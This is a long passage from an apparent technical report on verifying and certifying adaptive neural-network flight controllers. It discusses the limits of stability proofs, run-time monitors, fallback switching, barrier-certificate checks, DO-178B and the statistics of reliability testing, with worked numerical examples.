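A Lyapunov proof applies to the aircraft only as far as its equations describe the aircraft. Many proofs assume that outside disturbances stay within a known limit. Nguyen warned that even a limited disturbance can make the weights of some adaptive controllers grow without limit. Suppose the correct weight is 1 and a sensor always reads 0.05 too high. At x = 1, the one-weight learner settles at 1.05. At x = 0.01, it drifts towards 6, because only a large weight can produce the extra 0.05 from so small an input. If the pilot then makes a normal movement, the prediction is six times the correct value.

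Designers can limit this drift by pulling the weights back towards zero, as the F-15's Sigma-Pi rule did. If the one-weight learner's weight also shrinks by 5 per cent at each step, it stays close to zero in the last example instead of drifting to 6. However, with an accurate sensor and x = 1, the weight settles at 0.91 instead of the correct value of 1. Nguyen described this as a basic trade-off between accuracy and robustness. The trade-off was milder in the F-15, because its rule weakened the pull as the control error shrank.

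Rysdyk and Calise (2005), in *Robust Nonlinear Adaptive Flight Control for Consistent Handling Qualities*, used Lyapunov analysis to derive learning rules of this general kind for a controller built like the second-generation F-15 system. The rules guarantee that the quantities in the analysis stay bounded, but a bound is useful only if it is small enough. A pitch error is bounded whether it stays below 2 degrees or below 60. Jacklin and colleagues pointed out that Lyapunov theory doesn't directly give the size of the bound or the time needed to reach it.

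Most proofs also assume that the designer knows the form of the equations and that only the numbers in them are uncertain. A jammed rudder breaks this assumption for a purely linear model, because it adds a constant push that doesn't depend on the pilot's input. Suppose the correct weight is 1 and the push is 0.5. When the pilot's input is 1, the response is 1.5, so the one-weight learner sets its weight to 1.5. If the pilot then reverses the input to −1, the learner predicts −1.5, but the real response is −0.5. Adding a constant term to the model would solve this, but the designer would have to anticipate the need for it.

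Delays are easy to leave out of the equations too. Suppose the learner receives each error one step late, with K = 0.5 and x = 1.5. Without the delay, each step would multiply the error by −0.125, and the error would fall below 1 per cent of its initial value in three steps. With the delay, the error oscillates and grows by about 6 per cent a step. The delay lowers the largest safe input from 2 to about 1.4. Nguyen noted a similar effect in adaptive controllers, which tolerate less delay as the adaptation gain rises. A stability proof alone would not reveal this problem, because standard Lyapunov theory shows that a system is stable but not how close it is to becoming unstable. For fixed controllers, gain and phase margins measure how close.

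Control surfaces also have end stops, which are left out of simple proofs. Suppose an aircraft needs 20 degrees of deflection but the surface stops at 15. The 5-degree shortfall remains, and if a learner adds a tenth of it to the command at each step, the command will reach 55 degrees after one second. If the aircraft then needs only 5 degrees, the surface stays at its stop for another half-second while the command comes down. Pausing the learning when a surface reaches its stop prevents this, but the proof then has to cover the pause.

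Proofs usually also assume exact arithmetic. Rounding can stop a weight from changing when the corrections become very small, so the error never quite reaches zero. This matters far less than the other assumptions if the program stores enough digits.

Engineers can still use a proof to identify which conditions to check in simulation and in flight, such as the size of the inputs, the delays and the distance from the end stops. If a project presents a proof without listing these conditions, a reviewer can't tell whether the proof applies to the aircraft.

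### Stable learning can still be wrong

Yerramalla treated stability as a heuristic measure of correct operation, a useful sign but not a proof, and a stable network can still be wrong. With an input of zero, the one-weight learner is stable because V never rises, but it keeps whatever error it started with. The two-weight networks described earlier both reached zero error on their data, yet one gave an answer five times as large as the other when the inputs separated.

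Liu and colleagues reported that the Dynamic Cell Structure had difficulty learning when the data were too uniform, contained sudden jumps, or arrived at varying rates. Steady cruise produces uniform data, and a control surface that suddenly breaks produces a jump. In such cases the network might fail to give the flight controller better estimates, which was its only purpose.

Jacklin and colleagues observed that a network with incorrect weights can still give excellent control, because many combinations of weights produce the right surface movement in the current flight condition. The danger is that the combination may no longer work when the aircraft moves to another condition. Nguyen held that incorrect learning is worse than none. This is a sensible rule for a healthy aircraft, where the fixed controller already works and the network has little to add, but it is too strong as a general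 rule because slightly wrong corrections can still help a badly damaged aircraft.

### Avoiding or limiting the learning

Often the simplest way to avoid these problems is to use a controller that doesn't learn. In 2008 Jacklin called it good practice to choose a fixed design whenever one performs acceptably. The most common form of adaptation in flight control was gain scheduling, which involves no learning. Engineers work out and store a set of controller gains for each of many flight conditions, and the computer selects a set based on the current speed, altitude and configuration. The controller is fixed at each condition, so engineers can calculate its stability margins and test it in flight. The computer interpolates between sets for the conditions in between, though Jacklin and colleagues warned that this may work poorly where the aircraft's behaviour changes sharply.

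Gain scheduling becomes impractical when it has to cover failures. A schedule covering ten speeds and ten altitudes needs 100 sets of gains. The F-15 had eight main control surfaces, counting left and right separately. If any one of them could jam at any of 21 angles, there would be 168 possible failures, which would require 16,800 more sets. Two jammed surfaces at once would add more than 1.2 million. The computer would also have to identify the failure before it could choose the right set. Real surfaces can jam at any angle or lose any part of their area, so no list of failures would be complete.

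Learning is therefore most useful for conditions that nobody can list in advance. Jacklin and colleagues cited damaged aircraft, docking spacecraft, and robots whose loads change. The F-15 flights weaken the case for learning somewhat, since the team had to adjust its network extensively for the particular failures it tested. For a short list of expected failures, a schedule of stored gains might have worked as well and would have been much easier to verify.

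Engineers can also let the network learn for a time and then freeze it. If they do this on the ground, they can use the methods for fixed networks, including those that bound the error between test points. If the software freezes the weights in flight, the network's later behaviour is repeatable, but nobody has checked those weights. The frozen network also can't adapt to a second failure. The freeze has to come after the network has learned the full correction but before noise can spoil it.

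A designer can also keep the learning and limit its effects. Suppose a limiter keeps the network from moving a control surface more than 2 degrees either way. Engineers can then test the fixed controller with every kind of correction within those limits, including rapid swings between them, without knowing the network's weights. If the aircraft stays controllable in all of these tests, the network can't make it uncontrollable in the conditions they tested. This approach deals with unknown inputs and histories more directly than the other alternatives, because the argument doesn't depend on what the network learns.

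Choosing the limit is difficult because a correction small enough to be harmless on a healthy aircraft may be too small to save a damaged one. The F-15's floating limiter, which blocked only sudden changes, was a compromise. Designers can also limit the weights, but Nguyen cautioned that the system may still become unstable if the aircraft's behaviour changes substantially. Nguyen also recommended using as few adaptive parameters as possible, which leaves less for engineers to verify.

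### Newer work on systems that keep learning

Research on online learning has grown well beyond flight control, but *A Systems Theoretic Framework for Online Machine Learning with an Empirical Application* (2025), a Virginia Tech thesis, found few if any frameworks for designing and applying online learning systems. It offers a general one, which treats online learning as a system and doesn't depend on a particular method of solution. Such a framework could help engineers with requirements, because they have to define what learns, from which data and for what purpose. But a framework that fits every method can't solve the problems of speed and stability, because these depend on the learning rule, the gain and the inputs, as the one-weight learner shows.

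The thesis also notes that theorists have studied online learning extensively, partly through convex optimisation, which deals with error functions that have no poor local minima. Regret is the learner's total error minus the total error of the best fixed weights chosen with hindsight. A standard result is that, for common methods, regret grows no faster than the square root of the number of steps. The bound on the average excess error per step therefore halves when the learner runs four times as long.

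This partly solves the problem that defeated the determinism argument, because the result holds for any sequence of inputs of limited size, without anyone having to list the sequences. But it limits only an average, and a controller can have a good average over ten minutes and still lose the aircraft in the first three seconds. The standard result also assumes that the learner's choices don't affect the inputs it receives next, which is false for a flight controller because every correction changes how the aircraft moves.

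## Monitoring a learning network during flight

A proof about a learning network depends on conditions such as stationary data and limited disturbances, which may not hold when an aircraft is in trouble. So researchers on the F-15 programme also developed run-time monitors, programs that check a network while it operates and raise an alarm or disengage it when its behaviour looks wrong. With a monitor, engineers do not have to prove beforehand that the network will behave well in every situation, but they need evidence that the monitor will detect bad behaviour early enough and that something safer can take over.

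A monitor can examine the data entering the network, the changes inside it, or its output. NASA Ames built a tool to monitor the output, and a group at West Virginia University worked on all three.

### Error bars on the network's output

The Ames program, called the Confidence Tool, calculates an interval around the network's output that should contain the correct value with a probability of 95 per cent. Gupta and Schumann, in *A Tool for Verification and Validation of Neural Network Based Adaptive Controllers*, described it as a Bayesian method. It treats the weights as uncertain and works out how likely different values are, given the data the network has received. The standard Bayesian formula for the variance of an output is:

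σ² = 1/β + gᵀA⁻¹g

Here 1/β is the variance of the noise in the data, and g lists how much the output changes when each weight changes slightly. The matrix A measures how tightly the data constrain the weights, and its entries grow as data arrive. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the 95 per cent interval extends 1.96σ either side of the output.

For the one-weight learner of the previous section, which predicts wx, g is x. A is α + β × (the sum of the squares of past inputs), where α expresses how strongly engineers expected a weight near zero before any data arrived. If α = 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, so that β = 100, the interval at x = 1 is ±1.97 before any measurements. Ten measurements at x = 1 shrink it to ±0.21, but the interval at x = 5, far from the data, is then ±0.37.

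Gupta and colleagues ran the tool on a simulation of the second-generation F-15 system at 20,000 feet and Mach 0.75. They made a canard fail while the pilot moved the stick one way and then the other. The stick movements brought out the effect of the failure and caused the network to adapt. The interval was narrow before the failure and widened sharply after it. Later stick movements still caused some adaptation, but by then the interval was much narrower.

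Gupta and Schumann showed three more simulated runs, each with a pilot command after 1.5 seconds. In the run without a failure, the network produced a small correction, and the interval widened briefly before narrowing again. In the other two, a control surface jammed at the time of the command, at a different angle in each run. The corrections were much larger and the intervals much wider. One of these failures brought the aircraft close to its stability limit, and in that run the network's output oscillated strongly within a very wide interval.

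In all four runs the interval changed as it should, but neither paper gave a width at which a pilot should stop trusting the network, or a rate of false alarms for such a limit. In the last run, an engineer could also have seen the waves in the output without the tool.

Jacklin and colleagues suggested using the interval as a signal to stop or restart learning. They also thought a modified version could guarantee a maximum error for certification. The tool has only two settings, which engineers can calculate from preliminary information about the noise in the system and its sensors. But it can't distinguish a local solution from the best one, so a network that has settled on poor weights can still have a narrow interval.

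A narrow interval can also mislead because, if the noise level is fixed, the correct outputs don't appear in the formula. Suppose a failure halves the aircraft's response after the ten measurements in the example. The interval at x = 1 still runs from about 0.79 to 1.21, although the correct value is now 0.5. To widen the interval, a program has to re-estimate the noise from recent errors or give old data less weight, and either method needs some wrong predictions first.

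Even when every assumption holds, a 95 per cent interval also misses the correct value one time in twenty, which at 80 outputs a second is an average of four misses a second. Reducing the chance of a miss to one in a billion would require an interval of about ±6.1σ, and the assumption of a normal distribution is least reliable for such rare errors.

### Watching whether the learning settles

A monitor that tracks the learning can detect problems that an output interval misses. Liu and colleagues built four such monitors for the Dynamic Cell Structure, using distance-based functions from their stability analysis. These functions fall towards zero as the network's match to the data improves. An engineer can then judge the learning from four graphs instead of several dozen.

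They tested the monitors on the jammed stabilator and the damaged aileron from the previous section. Each ten-second recording had 200 frames, with the failure at frame 100. The graphs had no prominent peaks before the stabilator jammed. The graphs rose sharply at each failure and then fell back as the network adapted.

A peak means that the network is changing quickly, not that it has gone wrong. The network should change quickly after a failure, but its output is unreliable until it settles. An alarm at every peak would therefore prompt the pilot to switch the network off just as it began to help. Yerramalla's method predicts how many learning cycles a network needs to recover, so the alarm could be set to sound only if the graphs were still high after that many cycles.

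Cukic, Fuller and colleagues (2006), in *Run-Time Assessment of Neural Network Control Systems*, combined the monitors' outputs into a single measure of confidence. One method used a set of fuzzy rules. The other used Dempster-Shafer theory, which represents each monitor's output as belief divided among "stable", "unstable" and "undecided". To combine these beliefs, they chose Murphy's rule, which averages them and then combines the average with itself once for each additional monitor.

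Averaging can hide a correct warning. Suppose three monitors each assign a belief of 0.8 to "stable", 0.1 to "unstable" and 0.1 to "undecided", while the fourth assigns 1.0 to "unstable". Murphy's averaging rule gives a combined belief of 89 per cent that the learning is stable. Dempster's original rule would give 100 per cent for "unstable", because a monitor that assigns all its belief to one outcome overrules the rest. That is safer if the fourth monitor is right, but a single broken monitor could disable a healthy network. The choice of rule matters because Liu and colleagues found that the four monitors reacted with different strengths to different failures.

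Yerramalla, Cukic and colleagues (2006), in *Stability monitoring and analysis of learning in adaptive systems*, used the same rule and reported that it detected learning that was moving away from a stable state. Yerramalla also plotted the trade-off between missed detections and false alarms as the alarm threshold changes. With a low threshold, the monitor detects nearly every unstable episode but also stops some learning that would have settled. A designer has to choose a threshold from this curve, which describes only the episodes in the test data. Cukic and colleagues called their evidence heuristic. They were still adjusting the fuzzy rules and planned a warning display like traffic lights.

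These monitors are very sensitive because they expect a new data point in every control cycle. According to *Monitoring techniques for an online neuro-adaptive controller*, however, they are ineffective for a network that stores data in a buffer and learns from it later. For such networks, the West Virginia group attached a "validity index" to each output, based on statistics that the network collects as it adapts. Liu (2005), in *Validating a neural network-based online adaptive system*, found that the index identified regions where the network had little data or had learned it badly.

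### Detecting unfamiliar data

Liu and colleagues built a detector that learns only from normal flight data, which are easy to record, because nobody can record every failure in advance. The detector uses support vector data description, which finds the smallest sphere that contains the normal data, and flags any new point outside that sphere as novel.

Real flight data rarely fill a sphere, so the method replaces ordinary distance with a measure of similarity:

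K(x, y) = exp(−|x − y|²/s²)

Two identical points have a similarity of 1, and the similarity falls towards zero as the points move apart. This lets the boundary follow the shape of the data. The setting s determines how quickly the similarity falls, and it can change whether the detector flags a point. For example, the normal data might consist of two points two units apart, with a new point halfway between them. With s = 1, the new point's squared distance from the centre is 0.77 and the limit is 0.49, so the detector flags it. With s = 3, the squared distance is 0.03 and the limit is 0.18, so the detector accepts it.

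Liu and colleagues trained the detector on 40 seconds of normal simulated flight, or 800 data points. Each point had seven numbers, four from sensors and three for the errors in the derivatives. They then tested it on the recordings with the jammed stabilator and the damaged aileron. In both, the detector gave its highest novelty scores after the failure, and the aileron data lay further outside the boundary than the stabilator data. They recommended setting the threshold at the greatest distance from the centre that the system can tolerate, which engineers have to find by testing in each application.

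The two recordings contain only 200 frames of normal flight before the failures, too few to establish the rate of false alarms, and Liu and colleagues didn't report one. Even if none of those frames caused an alarm and each counted as an independent test, the true rate could be as high as 1.5 per cent, or about 1,000 false alarms an hour at 20 frames a second. Forty seconds of flight also leave out most normal manoeuvres, so the detector might react as strongly to a climb to a new altitude as to a failure.

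Gusts and sensor noise also produce unfamiliar data. *Monitoring techniques for an online neuro-adaptive controller* distinguishes them from failures by how far the data lie outside the boundary and for how long. The filter keeps brief disturbances from reaching the network but lets through data from lasting failures, because the network has to learn from those. Distinguishing the two takes time, since a failure looks like a gust until it has lasted longer than a gust would.

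The detector also has to run fast enough for use in flight. Liu reduced the growth in computation for n data points from n³ to n^1.5 × log n. For 800 points, ignoring constant factors, this cuts the number of steps from 512 million to about 220,000.

Because the detector learns what is normal from recordings, it treats any fault in them as normal. It also does not check whether the network's answer is right, so familiar inputs pass even if the network handles them badly.

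### Choosing what to watch and where to set the limits

In *Addressing Control Research Issues Leading to Piloted Simulations*, Napolitano, Perhinschi and colleagues (2004) present a safety monitor they designed for the second-generation F-15 system. The monitor acted on its own alarms and covered nine groups of problems, including failed sensors, leaving the permitted flight envelope, low fuel, large errors in following the pilot's commands, and excessive activity in the network. A red flag returned the aircraft to its conventional controller. Some groups also had a yellow flag, which removed the simulated failure but kept the experimental controller running.

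The monitor calculated many of its limits from the recent behaviour of each signal:

upper limit = average + b × standard deviation + constant

Suppose a control surface averages 1 degree with a standard deviation of 0.2, the factor b is 3 and the constant is 0.1. The upper limit is then 1 + 3 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 1.7 degrees. If the surface begins to swing and the standard deviation rises to 1, the limit rises to 4.1 degrees, so the monitor allows larger deflections as the behaviour gets worse. A later version used the kind of floating limiter that the F-15 carried in 2006. The limiter's window can follow a slowly drifting signal indefinitely, so Napolitano and colleagues added fixed outer limits.

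They also loosened the limits for a short time after each simulated failure, because the expected disturbance would otherwise have ended the test. They could do this because the timing of the failure was available to the software in advance. A monitor on an aircraft with real damage would not have that information, so it might disengage the network when the pilot needed it.

The team considered 36 signals and concluded from simulations that none was redundant, since any of them could be the first to reveal a problem. In one simulated failure, the limits on the network's output triggered an alarm but those on the sum of its weights did not. In another, the reverse happened. The team nevertheless reduced the list to six signals (the error and the network output in each of pitch, roll and yaw) to make the monitor easier to validate. Tighter limits could offset the slower detection but would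 cause more false alarms.

Monitors generally have this difficulty, because engineers tune them on the failures they have thought of and the results look good for those failures. In one of the team's two longer demonstrations, the pilot flew smoothly and no alarm occurred. In the other, the flying was more demanding, and the monitor returned the aircraft to the conventional controller on each of the first three attempts to use the experimental one. The team considered this correct because the control surfaces had exceeded their limits. But how often a monitor interrupts a flight depends on how the pilot flies as well as on the network.

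### Switching to a trusted controller

An alarm is useful only if the aircraft has something better to switch to. In the usual arrangement, called a Simplex architecture, a complex controller flies the aircraft most of the time, and a simpler one, verified by ordinary means, takes over when the monitor detects danger. Engineers then need less evidence about the network itself, but they have to verify four other things.

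| Part | What engineers have to show | A fault that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | It detects dangerous behaviour in time, with few false alarms | It relies on the same faulty sensor as the network |
| Switch | It acts on every alarm and never without one | It runs on the computer that has failed |
| Fallback controller | It can fly the aircraft in its present condition | Its equations assume an undamaged tail |
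| Transfer | The aircraft stays under control during the change | The network is holding an aileron at 5 degrees and the fallback commands zero |

The fallback controller must take over while it can still recover the aircraft. Suppose a pitch error of half a degree doubles every half-second, and the fallback controller can recover only from errors below 8 degrees. The error reaches 8 degrees after two seconds. If the monitor's limit is 2 degrees, the error reaches it after one second. If the error must then persist for 0.125 seconds, the delay that Napolitano and colleagues used in one test, the fallback controller takes over with almost 0.9 seconds left. With a limit of 6 degrees, less than a tenth of a second is left. Lower limits give more time but cause more false alarms, each of which triggers an unnecessary transfer.

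The same test showed that a sudden return to normal can also cause trouble. The team froze the right stabilator 4 degrees from its normal position after 7 seconds and released it after 15. Two more alarms followed within half a second of the release, one for the roll error and one for the network's output. The network was probably still correcting for the frozen surface. Designers can soften such a jolt by fading one controller out as the other fades in, but this leaves the faulty network partly in control for longer.

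The hardest requirement to meet is that the fallback controller work on a damaged aircraft. The F-15 flights did not test this, because disengaging the experimental system also removed the simulated failure. After real damage, the conventional controller would take over an aircraft it was not designed for, and suddenly removing the ailerons' correction for a stuck stabilator could make things worse.

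Alternatively, the software could stop learning and keep the latest weights. This preserves a working correction but is a poor choice if the weights are already wrong. The software could instead return to weights saved before the alarm, but those may date from before the damage. If no available controller can fly the damaged aircraft, even a perfect monitor can only warn the pilot.

### Checking a safety certificate in operation

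The monitors of the 2000s detect signs of trouble, but none of them guarantees that the aircraft will still be safe a few seconds later. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, developed a monitor that does give such a guarantee, under stated conditions. It relies on a barrier function B, which assigns a number to each state of the system. The function must meet three conditions:

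1. B is zero or more in every starting state.
2. B is negative in every unsafe state.
3. Wherever B is zero or more, its rate of change plus α(B) is at least zero, where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0.

Suppose a cart must not hit a wall, and B is its distance from the wall in metres. With α(B) = 0.5B, the third condition limits the cart's speed towards the wall to half that distance per second. The cart may approach at up to 2 metres per second when it is 4 metres away, but only 0.5 metres per second when it is 1 metre away. If the controller always obeys this limit, the cart never reaches the wall.

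For a spacecraft or an aircraft, a suitable barrier function is much harder to write by hand, so researchers train a neural network to act as one. They must then prove that it meets the conditions in every state, which can take too long. If 100 test points cover one dimension, a grid over six dimensions needs a trillion points, but the single path the system follows needs only about 100. Henzinger and colleagues therefore check the conditions during operation, only in the states the system could reach soon.

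At each step, the monitor calculates a region that is certain to contain every state the system could reach within a chosen time. It then checks the barrier function's conditions throughout that region. If any condition fails, the monitor raises a warning and can trigger the fallback. The monitor needs only the limits on the controller's commands, not a description of how the controller works.

The test used a simulated satellite approaching another in orbit, with commands every 0.1 seconds. The table compares a proof done beforehand for all states with checks during operation that covered the next 20 seconds.

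| Barrier network | Proof for all states | Average time for each check in operation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 8 neurons | Valid, after 50 seconds | 4 ms |
| 4 layers of 8 neurons | Valid, after 253 seconds | 8 ms |
| 8 layers of 16 neurons | No answer after two hours | 4 ms without a violation, 8 ms with one |
| 16 layers of 16 neurons | Invalid, after 6 seconds | 4 ms without a violation, 9 ms with one |

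The guarantee depends on the checks finishing on time. Let ε be the time between observations and h the warning time the fallback needs, such as the time to stop a vehicle. Each check must cover the next 2ε + h and finish within ε. The extra 2ε allows for the time the check takes and the wait for the next result. If the satellite's fallback needed 5 seconds, each check would have to cover the next 5.2 seconds and finish within 0.1 seconds. Henzinger and colleagues proved that if the checks meet these requirements and the monitor reports no violation, the barrier condition holds along the system's path for at least the next h.

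This is a stronger result than a narrow confidence interval or a low novelty score, because it concerns the future and doesn't depend on a threshold tuned on past failures. Since the monitor treats the controller as a black box, the argument could also cover a network that is still learning, as long as its commands stay within the known limits.

The theorem requires every check to finish on time, but the published times are only averages. These are far below 0.1 seconds, though Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that checks can take longer near the edge of the safe region. If a check runs late when the system is about to leave that region, the fallback may not act in time.

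False alarms also remain a problem. With the invalid 16-layer network, the monitor warned on 5 of 323 simulated approaches when it looked 4 seconds ahead and on 181 when it looked 20 seconds ahead. It warns if the barrier function fails anywhere the satellite could go, even if the satellite would not have gone there. A fallback that needs to be warned early therefore takes over more often than necessary.

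The guarantee also holds only if the equations used to predict the motion are correct. That is a reasonable assumption for an undamaged satellite, whose orbit follows well-known laws. If an aircraft loses half an aileron, however, the equations become wrong in a way nobody has measured, and the aircraft could leave the region the monitor has checked. Engineers could enlarge the region to allow for many kinds of damage, but a larger region takes longer to check and causes more false alarms.

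## Deciding whether the evidence is enough for certification

Once a developer has assembled its proofs, test results and monitors, an aviation authority has to decide whether they are enough. In the United States this is the job of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which works with designated engineering representatives, experts who examine the evidence on the FAA's behalf. DO-178B specifies what the developer must produce, but as Jacklin pointed out in 2008, it contains no measure of how good a plan or a set of tests has to be. The representative and the FAA had to judge that themselves, which was hard for flight controllers that learn because there were no earlier approvals to compare with.

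### What DO-178B asks of a network

According to the companies Rockwell Collins and SIFT, civil certification rests on the idea that developers completely specify and verify a system's correct behaviour before anyone uses it. *Verification of Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, 2016) tested how far this idea applies by going through the objectives of DO-178B and its successor, DO-178C, for an example adaptive flight controller. The FAA sponsored the study but did not adopt it as policy.

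Traceability is an early difficulty. Developers link each requirement to the design and code that fulfil it, and link the code back to the requirements to find any code that no requirement calls for. In a neural network, they can't extend these links to individual weights. Wilkinson and colleagues noted that inspection often can't connect a network's structure to its requirements, so developers have to show the connection through the network's behaviour. For example, an engineer could trace one of the F-15's derivatives to the small network that produces it, but not to particular weights inside that network.

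DO-178C also has objectives for parameter data, meaning files of values that the software reads, and a developer might present the weights as such a file. This would help to show that the file is complete and unaltered, but it wouldn't show that the values are right. An engineer can compare a runway length in a database with the real runway, but there is nothing to compare a single weight with.

Jacklin listed traceability among the tasks that are no harder for adaptive systems, whereas Wilkinson and colleagues thought it hard to show that the links covered everything an adaptive system might do. Both views are reasonable, because the traceability document takes no more effort to write than usual but provides weaker evidence.

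Unintended function in ordinary software is usually extra code, but in a neural network it is a region of inputs where the weights produce an unwanted output, and no line of code corresponds to it. If the network is small and its weights are fixed, a limit on the error over the whole input range is better evidence than any tracing. If the network learns in flight, the function to be checked doesn't exist yet when the authority makes its decision.

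A frozen network easily meets the expectation that software behaves in service as it did in testing, but in a learning network only the code of the learning rule stays the same. Wilkinson and colleagues added that learning makes it harder to establish the maximum running time and memory use. The Dynamic Cell Structure, for example, adds nodes as it learns. If the program compares each input with every node, doubling the nodes doubles the search time, so a network that was fast enough on the ground might be too slow after an hour of learning. The Sigma-Pi network avoids this problem because its structure is fixed.

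| What DO-178B asks for | Frozen network | Network that learns in operation |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements traced to code | Possible for the network as a whole, not for single weights | Possible for the learning rule, not for what it learns |
| Tests that exercise all the code | Easy, but they show little about the learned function | Equally easy, and the function changes afterwards |
| No unintended function | Possible if engineers can bound the error for every permitted input | Possible only within limits that other software enforces |
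| Same behaviour in service as in testing | Yes | Only with the same starting weights and the same inputs |

Some developers were more optimistic. Jacklin reported their argument that ordinary methods can satisfy every guideline in DO-178B, even for adaptive software. But satisfying those guidelines would not be enough to show that an adaptive system is safe. In *Certification for Adaptive Controls*, Rushby pointed out that for a conventional flight controller, engineers must show both that the control algorithm is safe and that the software implements it correctly. DO-178B deals with the software. The code of a learning rule is short and could well pass, but the system can still learn something dangerous even if the code implements the rule correctly.

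### Why full coverage of the code says so little

Structural coverage, the share of the code that the tests have run, is useful for ordinary software because programmers write separate branches for separate situations. A coverage tool reports any branch that no test reaches, and an engineer then either adds a test or finds that the branch has no purpose.

The core of a network is a loop with no branches of this kind:

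1. Take the next neuron and set its sum to its bias.
2. Multiply each input by its weight and add the result to the sum.
3. Apply tanh to the sum and store the answer.
4. Repeat until no neurons are left.

Any input makes the computer run every line. If a tester set all 71 of a network's weights and biases to zero, one test would still give full coverage, even though the network would return zero whatever the aircraft was doing. Coverage would also be full if someone had loaded the weights for a different aircraft. Writing the loop out as separate multiplications wouldn't help, because a single run would execute all of them.

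Networks with ReLU neurons do contain a decision, since the code has to check whether each sum is negative. But all the neurons share that line of code, and a single test will usually include both negative and positive sums, which covers both outcomes of the decision. The ACAS Xu networks have far too many combinations of neuron states to check one by one, but the coverage tool would count the decision once.

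Wilkinson and colleagues judged structural coverage insufficient for adaptive systems. They wanted two techniques that did not exist in 2016: a comparable coverage measure for the values a system might learn, and a way to group values that behave alike so that one test could stand for each group.

An authority still has good reason to ask for structural coverage. The software around the network limits its inputs, scales its outputs, monitors it and switches it off. That software contains many decisions, and an untested branch in it could be fatal.

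### How much testing can prove

If tests of the code reveal so little, an authority might instead require enough hours of operation without a failure. The usual target for catastrophic failures in civil aircraft is fewer than one in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explained that this target isn't excessive. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. The official target excluded software faults, an exemption they considered unreasonable.

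The amount of testing follows from a short calculation. If failures occur at a constant average rate λ, the probability of seeing none in t hours is

P = e^(−λt)

To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below λ, testers need a period so long that a system failing at that rate would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of getting through it:

e^(−λt) = 0.05, so t = ln 20 / λ ≈ 3/λ

With λ at one failure in a billion hours, t is about three billion hours, or 342,000 years. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need 342 years to complete the test, and a single failure would extend it. By the same formula, a hundred hours without a failure in a research programme support only the claim that failures are rarer than one in 33 hours.

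Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar result by a different route. They started with an observer who knows nothing about the software beforehand. After t₀ hours without a failure, this observer should put the chance of surviving another t hours at

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 without one is 50%. An observer must have seen a billion failure-free hours to have a 50% chance of seeing a billion more.

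Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, examined whether developers could shorten the test by correcting faults and projecting the improvement. In one experimental program, the probability of failure for each input fell from 0.98 after the first correction to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 corrections to reach a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight, with ten inputs a second. Because each successive fault is rarer, finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

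Faster computers have weakened this argument in one respect. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to their 1993 result in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and accepted that developers could now simulate very large amounts of testing. Three billion hours at 80 updates a second is about 860 trillion updates. At 20 million evaluations a second, the rate that Zakrzewski assumed for a small network, one computer would need about 500 days and a hundred would need five. But these runs are useful only if the simulated inputs occur as often as they would in real flights, including after damage, and if the program that checks the answers is correct. Littlewood and Strigini expected such doubts to become the new limit.

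The calculation becomes invalid earlier for a network that learns, because its failure rate may change. Butler and Finelli observed that testers would then have to estimate the rate separately for each stage of a flight, which takes even more testing. Littlewood and Strigini argued that correcting a program can introduce a new fault, so testers have to run it further to rebuild confidence. A network that learns in flight changes too often for them to rebuild confidence this way.

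### What other evidence has to carry the case

Since testing can't show that the target is met, most of the confidence has to come from elsewhere, possibly from the developer's record of good work. If a method has succeeded in all of n earlier projects and nothing else is known about it, Littlewood and Strigini put the probability that it succeeds again at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes in ten projects would still leave a 1 in 12 chance of failure, and no developer of flight-critical networks had a record of even ten projects in the 2000s.

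Duplicate systems don't solve the problem either. Separately written programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, and two networks trained on the same wind-tunnel data would share any error in it. Jacklin noted that two learning controllers with different designs may also bring the aircraft to the same final state along different paths, so comparing their commands can show a disagreement when neither is at fault.

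Littlewood and Strigini regarded the lack of continuity as a basic obstacle to validating programs, because a tiny change in the input can send a program down a completely different branch. A small frozen network with tanh units has an advantage over most software because its output has no such jumps, so engineers can bound its error between test points. But the proof of that bound relies on a mathematical description of the network and its surroundings, and the description can be wrong, as the F-15's nozzle data were.

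Combining these kinds of evidence gives more confidence than any one alone, but Littlewood and Strigini didn't expect the improvement to be dramatic. The more promising approach is to design the system so that the network can be less reliable. Suppose a simpler controller takes over whenever the network fails, and the takeover fails once in 100,000 attempts. If the two failures are independent, the combination meets the target even if the network fails once in 10,000 hours. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the network fails no more often than that takes about 30,000 hours of testing, or two weeks on 100 simulators. Most of the work is then to show that the takeover is reliable enough and that the failures are independent.

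Jacklin likewise thought that giving the controller a narrower task, or monitoring it in operation, could make up for missing proof of reliability. As an example of a narrow task, Cirrus had introduced a cockpit button in its light aircraft that levels the wings. The FAA had certified the button as part of the autopilot, which the pilot chooses whether to use. A learning controller that acts only when the pilot switches it on might qualify for a less demanding safety category in the same way. That argument is weaker for a badly damaged aircraft, where the pilot may have no other way to keep control.

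Developers can set out such arguments in a safety case. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) calls for explicit claims because no system is dependable in every respect and under all conditions. For example, "the network is safe" would be too vague, but someone can check that "the network can't move a surface more than 2 degrees from the fixed controller's command." Jacklin had a reservation about safety cases, since following every best practice doesn't prove that a system is safe, but conceded that software approved under DO-178B could be unsafe too.

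Experts still disagree about what the statistical limit implies. Some used it to defend DO-178B, arguing that if nobody can demonstrate a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours, approval based on good practice is the best option available. Littlewood and Strigini rejected this argument and complained that the industry had collected little evidence of how well the recommended practices work. The defence is at least arguable for conventional avionics, which have decades of service behind them, but it is much weaker for neural networks, which had no such history.

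### Approval to experiment and approval to sell

The F-15 flew with learning networks although nobody had solved these problems, because its approval was much narrower than a product certificate. NASA had to be satisfied that two trained pilots could fly a planned set of manoeuvres and recover from the worst failure the network could cause. A product certificate covers ordinary crews in all permitted weather for as long as the aircraft type is in service.

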